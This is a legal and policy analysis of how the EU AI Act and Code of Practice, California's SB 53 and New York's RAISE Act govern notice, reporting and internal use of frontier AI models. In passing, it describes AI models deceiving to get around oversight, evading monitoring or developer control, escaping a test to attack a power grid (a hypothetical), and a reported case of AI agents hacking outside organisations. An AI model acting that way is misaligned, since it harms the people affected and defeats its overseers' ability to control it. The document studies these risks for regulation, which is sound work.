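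Under Article 2(8), the EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Pistillo reads the provision as covering work that people do on a model, not work that the model does for them. On this reading, training a coding agent and testing it in a laboratory would be exempt until engineers started to rely on the agent for their own work.

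It may be impossible to identify when a company puts a model into service internally because, as Kwon and Casper point out, the company can move gradually from trying out the model to depending on it. Ten researchers might test a snapshot in the first week, and a whole department might be writing its code with it by the eighth, even though nobody decided to put it into service.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Articles 2 and 3, for instance by redefining "safety component", but left the disputed provisions unchanged.

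### Where the dispute stands

Pistillo, who first made his case in 2025 and revised it in May 2026, concludes that the provisions are compatible. On his reading, the Act covers internal use once the model is part of a system in service, except for systems built purely for science, but does not cover earlier development work. He still describes the question as open. Kwon and Casper, writing in January 2026, expect recital 97 to bring most general-purpose models that companies use internally for real work under the Act, though they add that key boundaries are untested.

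The Commission's example suggests that a model is probably covered if a company's EU staff use it to build or run the company's products. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. A company that relies on the narrow reading would have to be ready to defend it in court.

The argument that internal use counts as release under the EU AI Act is much weaker if all the staff who use the model are outside the EU, because the definitions refer to the Union market and to own use in the Union. A developer could avoid most of the uncertainty by keeping an unreleased model away from its European offices. The Act does apply to some AI systems abroad if their output is used in the Union. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs an internal research system overseas and shares the results with its staff in Europe. But this rule concerns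 systems, and it does not establish that the company has put the system into service in the Union, which recital 97 requires before the model counts as being on the market.

### What this means for the EU notice

If a company plans to train a model above 10^25 FLOP and sell it in the EU, the dispute over internal use doesn't affect its duty to notify the European Commission. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must notify it of systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market", so a planned release is enough, whether or not staff use the model first.

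The exemptions for research and development cannot sensibly postpone this notice. A model in training is always under development, so if those exemptions applied, no company would ever have to report a model before finishing it, yet Article 52 plainly requires some companies to do so.

If the company never intends to release the model outside the company, the FAQ's wording requires notice only if internal use itself counts as placing the model on the market. Under Pistillo's reading, a company that wants its EU staff to use the model for essential work plans from the start to place it on the market, so it must notify as early as it would for a commercial model. Under the narrow reading, the company could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and give a thousand engineers in Europe access to it without notifying anyone under Article 52.

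Many companies will not know in advance which case they are in. A developer might train five large experimental models and expect to sell the best one. Taken literally, "to be placed on the EU market" describes none of the five until the company has chosen. The chosen model may have crossed the threshold months before that, and the guidelines do not cover how to count the two weeks when this happens. The two weeks would presumably run from the decision to sell, which could leave the Commission with very little warning before the release. A cautious company would report all five at the outset, since each notice requires little more than an estimate of compute.

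Whether internal use counts as release matters only for a new pre-training run, because a company doesn't have to give separate notice of an internal version of a model it has already reported.

### The transparency report in California and New York

Both state laws require a developer to post a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

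Every frontier developer has to include some basic facts:

- the address of its website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on using it

A start-up could fit all this on half a page, and none of it requires an assessment of how dangerous the model is.

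Large frontier developers, those with group revenues above $500 million, must add summaries of their work on catastrophic risk. These cover the assessments they carried out under their safety framework, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. For example, a company that tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon would have to summarise the test and its outcome, but would not have to publish the underlying data. The company also largely chooses which tests to run, since the assessments are those its own framework calls for.

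A developer can meet these requirements by putting the information in a larger document, such as a system card or model card. The laws therefore mostly require what the leading companies already do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview is more than 200 pages long, far longer than a minimal transparency report would need to be.

The report has almost no value as an advance warning, because a developer can publish it when it releases the model, and state officials may see it no earlier than anyone else. It is useful as a record of what the company told the public about the model's risks at release, which people can later compare with what the model does.

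The state transparency report covers later versions of a model better than the EU notice does. A company that spends a year improving a reported base model with reinforcement learning owes the Commission no new notice, but it may well owe both states a new transparency report, depending on whether the modification is substantial. Neither statute defines "substantial", and Kwon and Casper note that large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide what counts.

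The states deal with internal use separately, mainly through the internal-use summaries that large developers send to officials. These developers' safety frameworks must also provide for a review of risk assessments when the company decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper criticise the statutes for leaving "extensively" undefined. The word could refer to how long or how much staff use a model, how many internal tools depend on it or how far the company relies on its output.

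### Four borderline cases

If an American developer lets thirty engineers in Paris use an unreleased model to write software for its products, this is not deployment under California or New York law, because the engineers are not third parties. Under EU law, it probably places the model on the market, because the engineers are using a working system in the EU for work that is close to essential to the company's products. If they were only testing the model for faults, Article 2(8) of the AI Act would probably exempt the work.

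The engineers may work for a French subsidiary, which is legally a separate company. That makes it easier to argue that the American parent has "supplied" the model to someone. It could also raise a question under the state laws, which combine affiliates' revenue but do not specify whether an affiliate is a third party. A court would probably avoid treating a wholly owned subsidiary as a third party, because the result would be strange.

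Both state laws expressly exempt access given mainly for evaluation, such as when a developer gives an outside security firm two weeks to try to make the model misbehave. If the firm keeps its access afterwards and uses the model to find flaws in its clients' software, the purpose has changed and the developer has probably deployed the model.

The EU has no equally clear exception. On a literal reading, giving a firm in Berlin free access could count as supply for use on the Union market. But the firm's evaluation is better described as testing before release, which Article 2(8) excludes. The exclusion would not cover a trial in which, for example, hospital staff used the system on real cases. Under a separate rule in Article 3, such real-world tests of AI systems do not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if they meet certain conditions.

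A developer might offer an unreleased model to forty companies so that they can look for weaknesses in their own networks, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Under the state laws, giving even one third party access can count as deployment, so limiting the preview to a small group does not exempt it. The developer might argue that the preview is exempt as an evaluation because it will learn from the partners' experience. But the partners mainly want to protect their networks, and the statutes do not specify whose purpose counts. The developer can avoid this dispute by publishing a transparency report before giving the partners access.

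In the EU, the location of the partners matters more than their number. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include offering it through a programming interface and copying it onto a customer's own machines, and none requires the offer to be open to everyone. Giving access to one partner in Germany would therefore count as placing the model on the market, even if that partner paid nothing.

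If all the partners are in the United States, the model is not yet on the EU market. It can reach that market if a partner builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. The Commission would then treat the original developer as the model's provider, unless the developer had clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU, in which case the partner would become the provider and take on the duties.

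Suppose a developer uses its model to design drug molecules and sells only the designs. The buyers never have access to the model, so under the state laws the developer has not deployed it and does not have to publish a transparency report, however large the business becomes. A chatbot's customers also receive only output, but they can put their own questions to the model, so it is available to them in any ordinary sense. A consultancy whose staff type clients' questions into a model and pass on the answers within minutes would fall somewhere between these two cases.

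The EU's approach leads to a different result. Designing the molecules is an internal process essential for providing a product to third parties, so under the Commission's example the developer has placed the model on the market, at least fairly clearly if the work takes place in the EU. If the developer runs the model in California and sells the designs to a drug company in Belgium, its system may fall under the Act because the output is used in the EU. But the Commission's example does not specify where the internal process has to take place, so it is uncertain whether the model is also on the EU market and the developer therefore has to give notice.

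## What the European Commission receives between the notice and release

The European Commission learns from a provider's notice that a large model is coming, but learns almost nothing about how dangerous it might be. Evidence of the danger comes mainly from two later documents, a safety framework and a Model Report. Companies send these under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments they can sign and follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act itself does not require companies to send either document.

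Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security Chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting say they had about 5 to 15 companies in mind.

### The safety framework

A company's safety framework covers all its models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the framework to define measurable levels of dangerous ability, called risk tiers, and outline the safeguards the company would need at each one. For biological weapons, one tier might cover models that give real help to someone with a basic science degree, and a higher tier might cover models that could help a state's weapons programme.

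In the framework, the company must also state when it will run quick tests during development, whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead, and who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles a company must assign: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate.

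The most useful item for advance warning is the company's forecast of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached so far. The company must make this forecast for each risk with defined tiers, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, along with its assumptions. The forecast need not name the model, but a regulator who reads that a company expects to reach the next biological tier "between March and September" knows roughly when to start asking questions.

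A company that signs the chapter must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission or at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, whichever is earlier. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. If a company sends its notice on 1 June 2027 and releases the model on 21 June, it must approve the framework by 7 June and send it by 14 June, a week before release.

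### The Model Report

The Model Report covers one model, or several closely related ones. It is due "by the time they place a model on the market", so a company can send it on the day of release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may delay the report by up to 15 business days. It must then send an interim report without delay, with only two of the full report's five parts.

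| Part of the Model Report | Main contents | In the interim report? |
|---|---|---|
| Description (Measure 7.1) | Design, training and abilities; past and expected uses; versions; the rules the model is meant to follow, including its system prompt | No |
| Reasons for proceeding (7.2) | Why the company considers the risks acceptable; what would change that judgement; how it made the decision | Yes |
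| Risks and safeguards (7.3) | Test results and methods; risk estimates; safety and security measures; plans for the next six months | No |
| External reports (7.4) | Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or reasons for not using outside evaluators | No |
| Changes to the risk landscape (7.5) | Discoveries that affect risk more widely, such as a much more efficient design or reasoning that people can no longer easily read | Yes |

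During a delay, the AI Office has the company's argument that the model is safe but not the full test results behind it. The argument has to be detailed and may well quote some of those results, but it is hard to check without the rest.

The full report gives the AI Office much more information. For each relevant test, the company must explain how it ran and scored the test, compare the scores with human performance where possible, and attach at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model was given and what it produced. The AI Office can ask for more examples. They can help explain a low score on a hacking test, where the model may have lacked the skill, run out of time or misunderstood the task. The company must also compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when testers bring out everything it can do.

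Two items concern models beyond the one in the report. The company must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". If engineers used it to write training code for its successor, the company must report that. The company must also describe the techniques it plans to use to develop the model over the next six months, including any help from other AI models, and how future versions and more advanced models may differ in ability and behaviour. A Model Report can therefore be the AI Office's first description of the next model's abilities. But under the Code, the description need only be "high-level" and the plans can change.

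Model Reports also partly make up for companies giving notice only once for each large pre-training run. If further training makes a released model materially more capable, the company must reassess the risks and complete an updated report before it releases the change. It has five business days after approving the updated report to send it to the AI Office, so the new version could be on sale for a week before the office receives the report, or longer if the company uses the 15-day delay. A company must also send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, the company will release a more capable one in less than a month, or the model is at least as safe as a reference model whose risks are already well understood.

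### The deadlines for one model

In the earlier example, the company gives notice on 15 February 2027, two weeks before it begins a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose it has signed the Code, this is its first model above the EU threshold, and it releases the model in the EU on 4 October. Its staff, all in the United States, start using the model for their work six weeks before the release.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Test results due to the AI Office? |
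|---|---|---|
| 15 February | The company sends its notice | No |
| 1 March | Pre-training starts | No |
| 15 March | Last day to approve the safety framework | No |
| 22 March | Last day to send the framework | No |
| 29 July | Pre-training ends | No |
| 23 August | Staff start using the model | No |
| 4 October | The company releases the model; the Model Report is due | Yes, unless the company delays the report |
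| 25 October | Last day for a delayed Model Report | Yes |

For the 33 weeks from 15 February to 4 October, the Commission knows about the model but need not have received any test results. A delayed report extends the gap to 36 weeks, and the public is already using the model for the last three.

For much of this period, the company has little to report because the model is still in training. The six weeks before release matter more, because by then the model works, staff depend on it, and the company is carrying out the full pre-release risk assessment that the Code requires. The AI Office could learn the results early only if it asked for them or the company volunteered them. In principle it can ask, because signatories must keep detailed records of their tests for the AI Office to request, and the chapter does not limit such requests to released models.

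An established developer may send even less. It already has an approved framework, which it must review at least every 12 months but does not have to rewrite for each model. After it gives notice of a new training run, the AI Office may receive no other document about that model until the day of release.

Neither document gives the AI Office a veto. The company decides whether the risks are acceptable under criteria it wrote, and it can release the model without waiting for a reply. If the office refused to accept a delayed report, it would get its evidence sooner, but the refusal would not by itself stop a release.

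### Models that never reach the market

The framework's deadline runs from the notice, but the Model Report's deadline depends on release. Suppose the company in the example decides in September to let only its American staff use the model. The AI Office has had the framework since March, but the Model Report never falls due. If the company had planned this from the start, it might not have owed a notice either. However, if internal use in the EU counts as placing the model on the market, the Model Report is due when that use begins.

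Signatories accept that they should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including its development before release. They must run quick tests at chosen points, for example after a certain amount of training or when more people gain access. They may continue to develop or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If a test in September showed that the model could break out of its controls, the company would have to fix the problem before continuing, even if the model had no customers yet.

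The company would not have to send the AI Office the result. An unreleased model may also get less thorough testing, because the full assessment is compulsory before release but otherwise depends on earlier results or on changes that call the company's safety case into question. The AI Office could still receive information through a serious incident report, or through the Model Report of a released product that the internal model was used to build.

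The Commission interprets the Act itself in a similar way. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that it is unsettled how far the office's powers extend to a model that a company is still testing. A company could therefore be required to assess an internal model but dispute whether the office may act on it.

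### Who has signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It lists xAI separately because xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. That chapter is optional for companies that neither develop models with systemic risk nor intend to, and the list does not show how many of the 21 have accepted it.

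Meta is the most prominent American developer missing from the list of signatories to the Commission's AI Code. It had announced its refusal to sign before the first signatures became public, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are also missing.

A provider that stays out of the Code still has every duty that the Act attaches to models with systemic risk, including the notice. It must also show that it complies by "alternative adequate means" and explain why they are adequate. The European Commission then assesses them. In practice, the provider sends the AI Office a report on how it intends to comply.

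That report is a weaker substitute as a source on a particular model because it covers how the company complies. The Code's deadlines also do not bind a company that has not signed it. If the company in the example had not signed, the AI Office would have no fixed date in October for receiving test results and would have to request them.

Signing the Code has a practical advantage for companies, because the European Commission has said that it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. But following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act.

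### How the AI Office has used the documents

Until August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. It preferred then, and still prefers, to use what the European Commission calls a "technical compliance dialogue", in which the office and a provider discuss how the provider assesses and reduces risks. It reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. These discussions are confidential, and no public account gives the office's verdict on any particular Model Report.

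The first formal requests for information, sent on 24 August, give some idea of what the AI Office still wanted to know. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the safety questions covered protection against model theft by people or AI, the access developers give outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. A complete Model Report should already cover the first two in some detail. Virkkunen added that some providers got no request because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, likewise reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

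By October, however, the AI Office had also sent requests to two signatories with which it was in close contact. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that article, reports that the office acted after it found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It is not public whether the disclosed documents included Model Reports. If they did, this would suggest that someone at the office reads the reports closely enough to find gaps, at least after something has gone wrong.

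Reading every Model Report closely would take many people, because the reports must include material that companies usually leave out of their public system cards, which can already be very long. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had called for 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit, and warned that hundreds of models could exceed the compute threshold within a few years.

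## California's summaries of risk from internal use

Section 22757.12(d) of California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of the frontier models they have built. They must do this every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose and communicate to Cal OES in writing. The duty applies whether or not they ever release the models, whereas the EU's Model Report is due only when a company places a model on the market.

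### Why the legislature wanted the summaries

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI bill in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice. They published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. In its September analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted the experts' warning that capable AI systems may learn to deceive, for example to get around oversight. The experts concluded that oversight should extend to internal testing and safety controls, and noted that policies on internal deployment are common for other high-risk technologies. The committee gave the further reason that transparency reports cover only released models, but "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment".

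In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described an earlier version of the bill that would have required large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, with redactions for sensitive material. Developers would also have had to give the reporting schedule, in days, in their published safety protocols. In September, legislators responded to opponents by replacing the published assessments with confidential summaries.

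### The duty, phrase by phrase

The duty to send summaries to Cal OES applies only to a "large frontier developer", which excludes any company below the $500 million revenue threshold. A company could raise $5 billion from investors, train a model with 10^27 operations and use it only for its own research. If it had almost no revenue, it would not have to send any summaries, even though outsiders could not see its most powerful model.

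The Act sets no minimum length or required contents for "a summary", so a single page without test results or methods might be enough. It never requires a company to send the assessment itself. *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, overstates the duty by describing it as one to disclose "any assessment" of these risks, leaving out the words "a summary of".

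"Any assessment" appears to cover work by outside firms as well as the company's own staff. It also covers assessments with reassuring results, because the section on how companies file refers to assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk", which would include those that found little to worry about. A company might argue that these don't count because the Act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk and they found none, but the wording of the filing section makes that argument weak.

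The phrase "resulting from internal use" applies to all of a developer's frontier models, including released ones that its staff still use. The Act does not define internal use, but its definition of catastrophic risk lists development, storage, use and deployment separately. A company could therefore argue that the risk of spies stealing a model from its servers results from storage, and leave it out of the summary. It could similarly argue that the risk of a model misbehaving during training results from development, though this would be less convincing if staff were already using snapshots of the model for their work.

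By default, summaries are due "every three months". The Act took effect on 1 January 2026, so the first were presumably due by about the end of March, but the Act does not specify a date or the period a summary must cover.

The developer can choose "another reasonable schedule", longer or shorter, and needs only to inform Cal OES of its choice. If Cal OES thought a yearly schedule was unreasonable, the state's Attorney General would have to persuade a court, because Cal OES could not impose a different schedule on its own.

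The sentence's closing words, "written updates, as appropriate", could mean either that a company must tell Cal OES when its schedule changes or that it must correct a summary when the facts change. The first reading is more natural because the words directly follow the passage about the schedule, but the second would be more useful to Cal OES, since models can change a lot in three months.

### Where the assessments come from

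Section 22757.12(d) requires a company to send Cal OES summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not require the company to carry out any assessments. That duty comes from the company's own safety framework, which the Act requires it to publish and follow. Under section 22757.12(a)(10), the framework must describe the company's approach to assessing and managing this risk, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the company commits to an assessment in its framework, it must carry it out and then summarise it for Cal OES.

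The value of the summaries therefore depends on what the company has promised. A company might promise to assess every new model before staff use it and again each month, or it might promise only one review a year, which would leave three of its four quarterly summaries with nothing new to cover. Either promise seems to satisfy the Act. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks, without prescribing any standards. Still, a framework that ruled out assessing internal use would be hard to reconcile with (a)(10).

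The word "extensively", which the law does not define, appears in section 22757.12(a)(4), on reviewing risk assessments before deployment or extensive internal use. Kwon and Casper treat it as the threshold at which internal use triggers obligations, but it matters less for the summaries because neither (a)(10) nor (d) contains it. A company that assesses the risks of letting five researchers try a new model therefore owes Cal OES a summary of that assessment, even if that use is not extensive.

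The vagueness does more harm to the review itself. A company could decide that use becomes extensive when 1,000 employees have access, or when the model writes half of the company's code, and a model could do a lot of work before either point. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, has more specific triggers for quick tests during development, including giving new teams access to the model, giving the model new tools and using it to run "significant internal operations". The first two would be easier to check than "extensively" because granting access normally leaves a record, but "significant" is about as vague as "extensively".

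### What counts as catastrophic risk

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's handling of the model must contribute materially to the harm. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

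- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than this kind of AI model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially. A fall in share value does not count as property damage, so if a model's attack destroyed $200 million of equipment and data and reduced the victim's market value by $5 billion, the incident would be below the financial threshold.

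An unreleased coding agent that can break into a power grid's control systems without human help has a capability covered by the definition. If it escaped from a test and caused a blackout that seriously injured 60 hospital patients, the incident would exceed the injury threshold and involve an unsupervised cyberattack. A company that identified and assessed a material risk of such an incident would have to include it in a summary.

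The summaries may not cover a model's ability to do AI research. A model that can design and train a much stronger successor could be the most consequential one a company uses internally, but faster research is not one of the kinds of conduct the law lists. It would count only if it could lead to listed conduct, such as the successor evading control, and to harm on the required scale. A company could decide that this chain of events is too speculative to be foreseeable and leave it out.

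Changes to the bill narrowed the definition in some ways and widened it in others. The July version covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", which could have included an employee using an internal model to attack a bank while directing every step. The final text probably excludes this case from the second category because a human directs the model. The July version also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", not just a single incident. If a model carried out 1,000 thefts of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but the final law might treat the thefts as separate incidents, each far below the threshold. Legislators widened the definition by lowering the threshold for deaths and injuries from 100 people to 50.

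Some opponents thought the definition too broad. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which called it vague and said it covered hypothetical scenarios. The group also objected to a threshold based on computing cost that is not in the final law, but its complaint that evading human control has no clear technical criteria still applies. For example, a coding agent that keeps running for ten seconds after a user tells it to stop has arguably evaded control. The thresholds for harm exclude most such cases, but a company still has to judge which of them could have led to something much worse.

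### One model on two schedules

Suppose a large developer assesses a new model on 8 January 2027 and lets its staff start using it on 10 January. Each week, engineers change the model by training it further on the company's code or giving it new tools. The company's framework requires another assessment of internal use only after a "substantial" change, and the company considers none of the weekly changes substantial. It releases the model on 20 May.

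The table compares two schedules for the summaries. The quarterly schedule makes them due on the last day of March, June, September and December, while the six-monthly one keeps only the June and December dates.

| Date in 2027 | State of the model | What Cal OES holds on it: quarterly schedule | What Cal OES holds on it: six-monthly schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Staff start using it | Nothing | Nothing |
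| 31 March | Engineers have altered it 11 times | A summary of the January assessment | Nothing |
| 20 May | Engineers have altered it 18 times; the company releases it | The same summary | Nothing, apart from the public transparency report |
| 30 June | It has been public for almost six weeks | The same summary, plus a new one if the company has made another assessment | Its first summary |

Under the quarterly schedule, Cal OES has no information about the model for 80 days. For the next 50 days, until the release, it has a summary that describes the model before the first of the 18 changes. Kwon and Casper describe a similar case, in which a company makes many small changes that together alter a system's abilities, and they call quarterly reports "periodic snapshots of moving targets". They also point out that a company can copy an internal system and adapt each copy for a different purpose.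 By March, the January assessment might be the only one covering a dozen different versions.

The chance that Cal OES hears about a model before its release depends on how long the company uses it internally. If that period is *D* days, summaries are due every *T* days and the model's start date falls at random within the reporting cycle, the chance that at least one summary falls due before release is

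*D* / *T*, or 100% if *D* is greater than *T*.

The model in the example spends 130 days inside the company. Quarterly summaries are about 91 days apart, so at least one is certain to fall due before release. On the six-monthly schedule, the chance that one falls due before release is about 71%, so it was somewhat unlikely that Cal OES would receive nothing. Claude Mythos Preview left the company after six weeks, when Anthropic gave it to outside partners. For a model that leaves that soon, the chance that a summary falls due first is 46% on a quarterly schedule and 23% on a six-monthly one.

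A developer could also choose a better schedule than the default. If it promised a summary within ten days of each assessment, Cal OES would have the January summary by 18 January. The summaries would still miss the weekly changes unless the developer also assessed the model more often.

### What happens to a summary at Cal OES

Cal OES must provide a confidential way to submit summaries, limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and protect them from access by anyone else. The Act requires Cal OES to review incident reports from developers and allows it to review those from the public, but has no similar provision for summaries. Cal OES also doesn't have to include summaries in the anonymised annual report on safety incidents that it must produce from January 2027, and the clause on sharing reports with other parts of government does not list them.

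Cal OES could therefore comply with the Act by storing every summary securely and reading none of them. The legislature almost certainly did not intend this, given the reasons for the requirement. If it happened, developers and the public would probably not find out.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a secure portal for both incident reports and summaries. It appears under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of Cal OES that coordinates the state's cybersecurity work. The page repeats the Act's sentence on summaries but provides no template or advice on what to include, so companies have to decide on the form themselves. It also doesn't give the number of filings or list the schedules companies have chosen, and the Act does not require Cal OES to publish either.

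The best public evidence of the state's capacity comes from the budget. Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) shows that the governor proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to set up the filing systems for incidents and summaries. The office would have 1,914 positions in total. The funding would start in July 2026, six months after the duties took effect. Legislators had amended the bill so late that its cost estimates did not include Cal OES. For the March hearing, committee staff recommended leaving the budget item open.

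If ten companies each filed four summaries a year, Cal OES would receive fewer than one a week, and two people could probably read them all. Judging the contents is much harder. To assess a claim that an internal model cannot get around its monitoring, a reader needs to know how such monitoring works and fails, and needs more information than the company's conclusion.

### What the companies have published

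Companies have said little publicly about the summaries. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, but the announcement does not mention the summaries for Cal OES. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The last two are especially relevant when a company gives a model access to its own systems. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May. It explains how OpenAI's practices fit California's law and the EU Code of Practice, and it also serves as the public summary of the safety framework OpenAI needs under the EU Code.

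Both companies also have voluntary policies that can go beyond the law. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to publish Risk Reports with some redactions and aims to have credible outsiders review them. This is closer to what the July version of SB 53 would have required than to a confidential summary, but Anthropic can change the policy if it becomes inconvenient.

METR's template has sections for both Model Reports and internal-use risk reports, so a developer could easily describe its summaries and their timing in its public framework. The legislature dropped the requirement to publish a schedule, so a company may share its schedule only with Cal OES.

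### Summaries or evidence

Kwon and Casper object that officials have to accept a company's description of its models because they do not see the evidence behind it. For example, if a summary states only that testers found no case of a model evading its monitoring, an official cannot tell whether the company ran 20 trials or 10,000. If the trials were independent and representative, 20 without a failure would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 14%. For 10,000 trials without a failure, that upper limit would be 0.03%.

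Kwon and Casper suggest that the state could require evaluation data and details of methods, set criteria for an adequate assessment, and establish procedures for responding when a company reports a serious risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues more broadly that transparency alone is not enough. The September amendments also removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. The final law includes very little verification for internal use, although Anthropic and the bill's sponsors both said that SB 53 applied the California experts' principle of "trust but verify".

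The best argument for keeping summaries short is security. A full account of how a model evaded its monitoring could help someone get another model to do the same, and an office holding such accounts from every leading developer would be an obvious target for spies. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups raised this concern even about summaries, in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also considered quarterly reporting unnecessary. They supported their view with the California Report's advice to take care when disclosing specific vulnerabilities. But that advice is about warning those who can fix a flaw before disclosing it more broadly, so it is a weak argument against a confidential report to the state.

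Another argument for summaries is that companies will be franker if they do not have to hand over all their evidence. Engineers who expect officials to read every test result may write less down. However, companies can be candid largely because what they submit is confidential, and the state could keep longer documents confidential too. A summary also gives managers and lawyers a chance to soften what the engineers found.

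Requiring full assessments instead of summaries would burden the state more than it would burden developers. A company has already written the assessment, and sending it might take less work than summarising it. Cal OES would need staff who can read hundreds of pages of technical results, and the two positions in the governor's proposal could do little of that work.

The security argument justifies keeping most of the evidence at the company, but officials could still inspect it there when a summary worried them. Kwon and Casper note that regulators in banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals already handle sensitive commercial information. SB 53 does not set up such inspections or expressly require a company to keep the assessments behind its summaries. Its five-year retention rule applies only to material the company redacts from published documents.

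The summaries may be more useful for investigating an accident than for preventing one, because even an unverified summary is a dated, written account of what the company believed. The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. If an internal model later caused serious harm, the Attorney General could compare the summary with the company's test results and with what its employees remembered.

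## New York's RAISE Act

From 1 January 2027, the largest developers will have to send New York almost the same summaries of internal risk that they already send California. They will also have to register with a new state office, which can write further rules. The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, focused instead on the moment before deployment and banned companies from deploying a model that was too dangerous.

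### From the first bill to the final law

The original bill, S6953-B, required a large developer to send its safety protocol to the state's Attorney General and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. It also barred the developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill's term for disasters roughly as large as those the final law calls catastrophic.

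Officials could have learned from the protocol how a company meant to test and secure its models, but not necessarily what the tests had found. The ban was the stronger rule, but it would not have required companies to get a licence. A company would have judged for itself whether a risk was unreasonable, and the Attorney General could have sued if it judged badly. The final Act does not include the ban. A company that releases a model it considers dangerous violates the Act only if it also breaks its own safety framework, makes a misleading statement or fails to make a required filing.

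The original bill would also have produced earlier warnings. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, the bill required developers to report safety incidents to the same two authorities within 72 hours. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the incidents that counted, including the theft or escape of a model's weights, the critical failure of a technical control, and a model acting without a user's request. The event had to be demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to have been hurt. If a spy copied the weights of an unreleased model, the company would probably have had three days to report it. Under the final Act, the company has to report the theft only once it has led to death, injury or a catastrophe.

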